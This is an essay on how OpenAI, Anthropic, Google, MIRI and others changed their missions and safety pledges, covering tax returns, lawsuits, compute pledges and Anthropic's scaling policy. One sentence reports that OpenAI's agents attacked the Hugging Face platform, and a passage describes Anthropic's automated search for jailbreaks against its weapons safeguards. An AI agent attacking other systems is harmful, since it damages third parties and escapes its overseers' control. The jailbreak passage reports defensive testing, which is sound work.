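If the directors of an American charity use its assets for anything but the purposes in its founding document, a state attorney general can take them to court, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can withdraw the charity's tax exemption. The charity also describes its mission on its annual tax return, though changing that description does not amend the founding document. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the IRS can use the description to judge whether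 the charity is keeping to its purpose.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a public purpose in their charters. Both promise to benefit humanity. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance the public purpose against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects. The directors decide how much weight each interest gets (Claims Journal, 2026). Most of the people the companies promise to benefit cannot sue over that balance, because only shareholders can, and they generally need to own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

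An ordinary company's mission places few legal limits on the company. The directors can usually change the mission whenever they like, although a company that deliberately misleads customers or investors about its conduct may break other laws.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have different legal forms but very similar missions, and concludes that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest. This is a little too strong, because Zico Kolter, the head of OpenAI's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that nobody had resisted. But it is hard to say how much money OpenAI gave up without knowing how long the delays were.

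### Nine years of tax returns

Willison extracted OpenAI's description of its mission from its returns for 2016 to 2024. The wording stayed the same in 2017, 2019 and 2023.

| Return for | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | It would advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" and be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would help the world build safe AI and openly share its plans and capabilities. |
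| 2018 | Removed the sentence about open sharing and working as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | Removed "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and "most likely to benefit" with "benefits". OpenAI would now develop and deploy safe AI itself. |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaced everything with one sentence: the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

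*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) lists six wordings, which makes five changes, not six. The word "safely" was only in the tax returns for 2022 and 2023, not in every return before 2024, as Gioino writes. But all of those earlier returns mentioned safe AI, so OpenAI did remove its last reference to safety in the 2024 return.

The founders had expected to become less open. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment. Elon Musk, a co-founder, answered "Yup". So the 2018 edit probably wasn't a response to a failed forecast. However, OpenAI gave no indication in its 2016 return that the openness was temporary.

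OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, but its tax returns still described it as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" through 2023. OpenAI could defend this wording because it had warned investors that it might never make a profit. That became harder in late 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured.

Critics have paid most attention to the removal of the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University scholar who first noticed the change, argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure, describes the edit as part of the restructuring.

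But OpenAI had already used this wording in its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, which gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The edit made the tax return match a sentence that had been on OpenAI's website for six years. The practical loss seems small, since an AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity, though Ebrahim is right that a shorter mission gives critics less to cite.

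### The forecast about money

When the founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, they said its backers had committed $1 billion, of which they expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Musk had suggested the figure a few weeks earlier so that the project wouldn't sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and had offered to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit eventually received about $130 million in donations, or about 13% of the pledge. Musk gave $38 million of this, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

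The pledge depended on the assumptions that the research would be fairly cheap and that donors would pay for it. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to the California attorney general, says that the founders expected to raise enough through donations, but that by 2018 the board could see that computing costs had made this impossible. As an example, it says that GPT-3 took over 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1.

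That comparison can't explain the decision, because GPT-3 came out in 2020. An analysis OpenAI published in May 2018 is better evidence. It found that the computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012. At that rate and at constant prices, the cost of a run would go from $1 million to more than $100 million within two years. The letter also puts the cost of developing GPT-3 in the billions of dollars, which is hard to believe. Microsoft's 2019 investment was only $1 billion, and a widely quoted outside estimate for the training run was about $5 million.

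Emails made public during Musk's dispute with OpenAI show that the founders were worried about money well before they restructured the organization. In 2017 they concluded they would need billions of dollars a year and discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. When the talks broke down that September, he told the others to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. Sam Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

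His colleague Greg Brockman was less sure what they could promise. In November 2017, he wrote in a private journal that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they formed a benefit corporation three months later, "it was a lie". The journal later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%." He thought it needed billions a year immediately and that even several hundred million would not be enough. He later sued OpenAI for becoming too commercial. He had therefore agreed before the lawsuit that donations would not be sufficient, but not necessarily with what OpenAI did about it.

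In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the company.

The failed forecast is a good explanation for this change. The founders had discussed the problem for two years, costs were rising, and people who agreed on little else agreed that OpenAI needed far more money. The forecast is a weaker explanation for the form OpenAI chose, because shares also helped to recruit staff. According to the Miami Herald, Musk also said publicly after the trial that Altman and Brockman had seen OpenAI as a way to become very wealthy.

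### Removing the caps

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a second change, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The letter of that month says that many potential investors had declined to invest because they found the existing structure unusual, and that those who did invest had demanded a change. OpenAI had known since 2018 that it needed a great deal of capital, so this time it faced no comparable surprise about costs.

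On October 28, 2025, OpenAI turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so Gioino confuses ownership with control when he writes that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control".

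Whether the nonprofit gained financially depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps totaled $500 billion, leaving aside the capped stake that the nonprofit also held. If OpenAI eventually paid out $400 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old terms and $104 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4.5 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The change therefore costs the public most if AGI makes OpenAI enormously rich, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

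### The agreement with California

The attorneys general agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to have the same mission as the nonprofit, publish the Charter, and report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation would normally balance the two, so on these issues the memorandum binds OpenAI's directors to the mission more tightly than the law requires.

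The mission is less secure. The company cannot change it without the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before approving a change. But the agreement does not give the attorney general a veto over the new wording, and the two boards have nearly the same members. In September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director who sits only on its board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the other nine directors also sit on the company's board.

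The agreement also records that the attorney general is "expressly and solely relying upon" what OpenAI told him, which makes OpenAI's statements commitments in a fairly strict sense. California sued the foundation and the company in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But it is easier to prove that a company endangered people than that it failed to benefit humanity, and the title page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair-competition and nuisance law.

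### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, arguing among other things that Altman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by turning a charity he had funded into a profit-making business. OpenAI denied that it had promised to remain a nonprofit forever. Its lawyers told the court that Musk had donated without conditions, according to The Decoder (2026).

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day and dismissed his claims. On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the trial did not settle who was right.

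Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so the result depended on when that period began. As the Daily Journal explains, OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. If the period began in 2019, it ended in 2022. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, which would have left him plenty of time to sue.

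The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal. Gonzalez Rogers warned that an appeal might be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, and said there was substantial evidence for the jury's answer.

The case shows that it is hard to challenge an organization in court when it changes its mission gradually. If a donor sues after the first step, the organization can say that little has changed, but if he waits until the change is obvious, he may be too late. An attorney general might have been a better plaintiff, but in April 2025 California refused to let Musk sue on its behalf.

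### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but the Charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise was meant to prevent a race that left no time for safety.

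This is an if-then commitment whose condition is itself a forecast. A chance above 50% within two years means that the median forecast for the rival's success is less than two years away. A rival can easily succeed without this condition ever being met. The forecaster in the first section, for example, gave the automated chemist an 88% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. If one rival is building the chemist, and none has appeared by the start of 2027, she puts the chance of success within two years at 40/92, or 43%. If there is still none at the start of 2028, the chance is again 43%, and a year later it is 40%, so it never reaches 50%. Unless she learns something new, the chemist will probably arrive without triggering the commitment.

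Competition makes this worse. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within two years, and three rivals are equally likely to build it first. Each has only a one-in-three chance of winning, so OpenAI could reasonably say that no single project has met the condition, even though a close race between several companies is what OpenAI was worried about in the Charter.

The Charter does not say who makes the forecast. Presumably OpenAI's board would, using incomplete information about its rivals. It would also judge whether a rival was "value-aligned", and so would be deciding whether its own company should give up the race. An optimistic forecast about OpenAI would also help the company avoid keeping the promise, which applies only if a rival is close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), by a coalition of advocacy groups, notes that Altman expects OpenAI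 to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he believes this, he is unlikely to think a rival is about to get there first.

By some forecasters' estimates, the condition for OpenAI to stop may already be close to being met. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's highest estimate, a 65% chance of AGI before 2028, and thinks Anthropic has an 80% chance of being first, should give Anthropic a 52% chance of building AGI first by then. If they put the chance of AGI at 50% instead, Anthropic's chance falls to 40%. OpenAI's duty to stop would then depend on whether 65% or 50% is the better estimate, and forecasters often can't settle a difference of that size.

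Not For Private Gain found the clause still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but found little public indication of how the company regards it. The agreement with California says the Charter describes the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission", so OpenAI could not easily dismiss the Charter as a historical document.

OpenAI's newer statements omit the promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, lists five principles and says only that OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. In a policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named the same five principles as its guide. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change, but did not say whether the new principles replace the Charter's. If OpenAI still intends to keep the promise, it could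 say who will make the forecast and how often.

### An institute that reported its own failure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, has changed direction more sharply than OpenAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and act on it. Within a few years he had decided that this was a serious mistake, and the institute turned to research on making such a machine safe. He abandoned the forecast because he no longer believed the argument for it, not because a machine had failed.

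In 2017 the institute began looking for a new foundation for AI systems whose reasoning people could understand well enough to make them safe. The researchers wanted to avoid relying on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train today's models. In 2018 the institute said it would keep most of its new results private by default. At the end of 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

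A year later its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the whole approach had been wrong.

This account is unusually frank. No deadline had passed, and the institute could have called the change a new priority, as organizations often do. Soares also avoided the defences that Tetlock's experts used, such as saying the forecast was wrong only about timing. But the institute had kept the research private, so its donors could not have discovered the failure themselves, and they still can't judge which of the three explanations is right.

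In January 2024 the institute put policy first, public communication second and research third. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, because it thought safety research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Both the failure of its own research and the rapid progress of AI elsewhere contributed to this view. After ChatGPT appeared, the public also became much more interested in the subject, which made a policy campaign look more promising than it had in 2020.

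The institute's official mission, to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact, had hardly changed since the institute took its present name in 2013. OpenAI's mission is very similar, but OpenAI concluded that it should build AGI, while the institute concluded that nobody should build it yet. Both missions therefore give staff little guidance on what to do.

### Google's weapons pledge

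Google made a promise in 2018 that it later removed without blaming a failed forecast. After thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, chief executive Sundar Pichai published a set of AI principles. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. Because this commitment covered particular applications, it was much easier to tell whether Google was keeping it than it would be with a mission.

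On February 4, 2025, Google published new principles without the list. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" and that democracies should lead. They also said AI had become widely used since 2018.

Neither point shows that an earlier forecast was wrong. Pichai had said that Google would be willing to adapt its approach as it learned, but not that the pledge depended on a calm world. International competition gave Google a reason to drop the pledge, but Google could still have kept it.

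Money is another possible reason. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. In July 2025, five months after Google dropped the list, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The timing fits a commercial motive but also the stated one, since a company that wants to help democracies compete would probably work with their armed forces.

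Google did not need permission from a regulator or a charity's board to change the pledge, and the employees who had pressed for it in 2018 had no legal right to enforce it.

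## Safety pledges with a date or a budget

Google's weapons pledge listed things the company would not do. Other safety pledges are promises to do future work, usually with a date or a budget. For example, the company with the automated chemist could promise to spend 5% of its research budget on safety, to publish a testing plan by June 2027, or to have a working test by January 2028.

In June 2027 anyone can check whether the plan is on the company's website, though judging its quality takes an expert. The spending is harder to check, because outsiders can't see the accounts and the company decides what counts as safety research. The company could also spend all the money it promised and learn nothing. The public most needs a working test, but the company can't be sure of producing one, and someone has to judge whether it works.

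### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would work out how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within the decade. It aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027, but said it was "not guaranteed to succeed".

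The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, check that it was trustworthy, and then use vast computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. OpenAI would count the effort a success only if it convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

The promise of computing power was firmer. OpenAI said in the announcement that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort, and later added that it would do so "over the next four years". Suppose it had secured 10,000 chips by then. If OpenAI meant 2,000 chips for the whole period, the researchers would get 8,000 chip-years of computing. If it meant 5% a year, they would get 500 chips throughout, or 2,000 chip-years.

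One source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said that nobody ever told the team which of these OpenAI meant. The company might even have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth. On that reading, OpenAI could not have broken its promise before the summer of 2026.

The pledge was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would also have become easier to keep as the company grew. If OpenAI's total computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would be under 7% of it after one year and about 0.25% after four.

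About half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The team did publish some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage prevented more ambitious work.

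Sutskever had voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's anonymous sources said the team found it harder to get chips without him, partly because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for them. Another said the problem had existed from the start. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people, moving the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His account makes those of the anonymous sources more credible.

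OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about future ones. That emphasis could be a good reason to change the research plan, but it doesn't explain why the team had been short of chips for months. OpenAI did not say that superintelligence now looked further away or that the problem had turned out to be easier. Competition for chips and the fight over Altman's job explain the outcome better than a failed forecast does.

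In July 2024, after several US senators asked about the pledge, OpenAI replied, without giving further figures, that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company.

The original announcement partly supports this reply, because OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the 20% for "superintelligence alignment", and said the new team's work would add to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts that existing work toward the 20%, it has made the promise much easier to keep. On the other hand, 20% of all its computing resources would be far more than 20% of what it had secured by July 2023. Without figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new pledge is larger than the old one.

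The July 2027 deadline is seven months away. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly that it has met, moved or dropped the deadline, and the team responsible for it no longer exists. OpenAI's most similar current target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An automated researcher was supposed to be the team's main tool, so on OpenAI's current dates the tool would arrive eight months after the team's work was due to be finished.

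Companies still make spending pledges with similar gaps. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said it and Accenture, a consulting firm, "each expect to invest at least $1 billion" over five years in independent evaluation of AI. As worded, this is a forecast. The announcement also gave no yearly amounts, so the two companies could leave most of the spending until 2031.

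### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The voluntary commitments that the White House had collected from AI companies in 2023 had no comparable deadline. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company had to say at what point a risk would be intolerable and how it would stay below that point. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows companies to change their approach later if they explain the change publicly.

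| Position in February 2025 | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Had published a framework before signing | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published one after signing | Naver, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere |
| Published a draft | xAI |
| Had not published one | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The companies in the last row were still missing from METR's list in December 2025. Four more companies had joined after the Seoul summit, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, were on the list.

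The deadline probably had some effect, because several companies published frameworks in the last week or so before the Paris summit. But it did not prompt the three frameworks that already existed.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reached a harsher verdict on February 19. It found that most of the sixteen had not fulfilled every part of the promise, and it named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. Meta had published on time, so the complaint against it must concern its framework's contents. Nine or ten of the sixteen succeeded if publishing a document is enough, but fewer did if the contents also have to meet the promise.

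xAI's draft was eight pages long and applied only to unspecified future models. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, which made it due by May 10, 2025. It missed that date without acknowledging it on its official channels, and released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July. The revised framework is dated August 20, more than three months late.

A company controls when it finishes a document, so it has fewer excuses for publishing one late than for making a discovery late. If it doesn't yet know how to measure a dangerous ability, it can say so in the document and still publish on time. xAI set its second deadline itself, after seeing how other companies had written their frameworks, so it's hard to blame the delay on an unlucky forecast.

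### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a safety policy that it no longer thought it could follow alone. The new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), requires the company to publish dated safety goals and report whether it achieves them. Anthropic hoped that public goals would push its departments to cooperate on work that might conflict with commercial priorities. It said it would "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because the company could not meet it.

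Anthropic logs the changes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) and keeps the old wording in an archive, *Previous goals* (2026). By early December 2026 these goals had reached the archive:

| Goal | Original date | Revisions | Outcome | Reason given for changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Two projects under way by April 2 | |
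| Plan an extremely secure research environment: an inventory, with rough costs and timelines | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security | Resources went to broader security work, and later to "other work" |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | New name for the technique | Achieved | The old name suggested too narrow an approach |
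| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | April 1, 2026 | None | Finished March 29; no follow-up goal | Internal processes would keep the work moving |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | None | Declared complete on July 8 | |
| Check Claude's training and behavior against its Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Wording changed on July 10 | Partly achieved; retired October 19 | The training-data check found nothing new, and Anthropic was reconsidering its alignment goals |
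| Automate the search for holes in safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | January 1, 2027 | None | Finished October 6, 2026 | |

The policy proposals were already public on June 10, three weeks before the deadline, when Constantin (2026) reported on them in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

The automated search for jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards, is the clearest success. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them together. It tested its system on eight questions against three generations of safeguards. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

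However, the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic describes a test only of the biological safeguards. Beating the best submission is also not quite the same as matching everything the outsiders found, because different people may find different weaknesses. Anthropic judged that its findings were more substantial overall and said it would publish more about them.

Anthropic had doubts about isolated networks in May, but by October it had built prototype environments and planned to run models in isolated ones "in the near future". This is narrower than isolating all its research, but Anthropic evidently did not abandon the idea when it delayed the security plan, and its May forecast now looks too pessimistic.

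In July, Anthropic changed its deadline for updating the public Constitution. It had originally promised an update within 90 days of relevant internal updates, but now promised one within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version. If it revised the document internally on January 1 and deployed the model on May 1, the public update would be due on July 30 instead of April 1. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it makes the deadline later. There is a good argument for the change, since the public learns little about Claude from a draft that no model has been trained on.

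### Can a company grade its own goals?

Anthropic's log lets a reader compare the old goal with the new one and see when it changed and usually why. Anthropic even logged the correction of a typing error that had put the deadline for the security plan on September 15 instead of September 30. Not every change made a goal easier. In October, Anthropic added the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platforms to a large security goal due in July 2027. If OpenAI had kept a similar log for Superalignment, the team would at least have known what the 20% pledge meant.

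Anthropic also reported failures that outsiders could not have discovered, such as its less thorough attempt to find holes in its own safety arguments. It had made similar disclosures before it had a roadmap. In October 2024, on the *Responsible Scaling Policy* page where it records changes to the policy, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after the three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, explaining that the extra days had improved the tests and that it wanted to avoid rushing them. The disclosure was scrupulous, since few people would have noticed the delay, but doubling the limit was a large change to make over three days.

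The roadmap's weakness is that Anthropic chooses the goals, edits them and decides whether it has met them. Some of its grades are vague. For example, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the security plan, although the plan was supposed to include physical security controls and Anthropic had mostly worked on other things. The published version is also redacted, though employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company can read the full one.

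Anthropic's promise about not weakening goals is also hard to break, because a company that can't finish a project can nearly always find another that is a better use of its staff, and then it is changing priorities rather than failing. Anthropic may have been right each time it did this. But it has not recorded any case in its log of weakening a goal because it could not meet it, and a less honest company's log would look the same.

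Anthropic publishes dated goals because it thinks they help it get difficult work done. In May it declined to set one for a major data-retention project involving customers' data, saying its internal processes would be enough. If they are enough for that project, it isn't clear why the others need public goals.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that a company can have both firm commitments and looser goals, but complains that Anthropic's remaining commitments aren't really commitments either. His complaint is about the whole policy. In the roadmap, Anthropic is honest in calling its goals nonbinding, and by doing so it warns regulators and customers not to rely on the dates.

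It would help to have outsiders grade Anthropic's roadmap goals. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic has said that such evaluators can verify whether a company is keeping its safety commitments, but it doesn't regard the roadmap goals as commitments, so it would have to ask the evaluators to grade those too.

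### The goals still open

Two policy goals that Anthropic added in October are due soon. By December 15, 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. By January 15, 2027, it plans to publish either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to make one.

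Neither deadline had passed by December 5, and the roadmap still listed both goals as open in late November. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive discussed both subjects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". That description suggests that fuller proposals will follow. But Anthropic could later decide that the essay itself meets one of the two goals, since it decided only in July that the policy framework it had published in June met its earlier goal.

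The date of the large security goal, which is meant to protect Anthropic's models against theft and tampering, is a more serious problem. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and it expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. But it doesn't plan to finish this one until July 1, 2027, and even then it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list.

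Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It did so mainly to secure its models against theft and improve their alignment, and said it would wait longer if necessary. If automated research becomes possible in January, six weeks would cover about a quarter of the time from then until the security goal is due.

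## If-then safety commitments when the condition comes near

An if-then commitment sets a condition without a date. For example, the company with the automated chemist could promise that if the system becomes able to design nerve agents, the company will keep it off the market until the company can reliably block requests for them.

A company that makes an if-then commitment doesn't have to forecast the date when its model will become dangerous, but it still has to forecast how long it might have to wait for safeguards. Suppose its tests give six months' warning and the safeguards take eighteen months to build. The company then has to hold back its product for a year. If the safeguards take five months, it doesn't have to stop at all. The commitment may therefore cost almost nothing or a great deal of money, depending on the length of the delay.

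If the gap is long, the company also relies on its rivals to wait, or on governments to make them wait. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted if-then policies in 2023, and in 2026 both had to decide whether they could still keep to them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because models that capable were still several generations away.

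In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The policy also included an exception, which Anthropic widened in the second version.

| Version | If the safeguards were not ready | When Anthropic could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
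| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause training or delay release | If another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic explains its decision in a public Risk Report, which its board and its oversight trust must approve if the decision rests partly on how little risk Anthropic adds |

Under the second version, Anthropic also had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the escape clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, and many people thought the pause was binding.

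Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models were below the threshold, though it wasn't certain they had crossed it. By then it had built classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, at a cost it describes as reasonable. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic did not have to pause.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the unilateral pause. It kept the ASL-3 protections and promised a significant effort to match any rival's better ones, if it could do so at a similar cost. Many of the stricter safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if its rivals were lax, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if its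 rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, along with its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It has revised the policy since February but does not appear to have restored the pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it at greater length than the company did. He and the company argue that the thresholds proved ambiguous, that no company could build the higher safeguards alone, that one company pausing alone would not make anyone safer, and that heavy consequences for crossing a threshold made it harder to assess risk honestly.

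### Were the thresholds too ambiguous?

By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials end.

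When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company can still keep its promise by treating every doubtful case as a crossing, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Anthropic complains mainly that a doubtful case doesn't convince anyone else. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to show governments and other companies. Ambiguity is therefore a good reason to stop relying on thresholds to persuade outsiders, but a weaker reason to stop using them inside the company.

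Caution is harder to justify when the safeguard is a pause. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Unnecessary filters would waste some money and inconvenience some biologists. But if Anthropic paused for two years every time it had this much doubt, four out of five pauses would be unnecessary. So adding safeguards before confirming that a model has crossed the threshold, which worked for ASL-3, may not work at higher safety levels.

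Chris Painter of METR, whose reaction Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, thought Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He liked the new Risk Reports, but worried that without sharp thresholds, danger might increase gradually with no single moment that set off alarms. The reports only partly solve this problem, because a reader who finds the risk slightly higher in each one still has to decide when it has become alarming.

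### Safeguards that one company cannot build

Anthropic intended its highest levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, to protect against thieves backed by powerful governments. It cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, says that the strictest of RAND's five security levels is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

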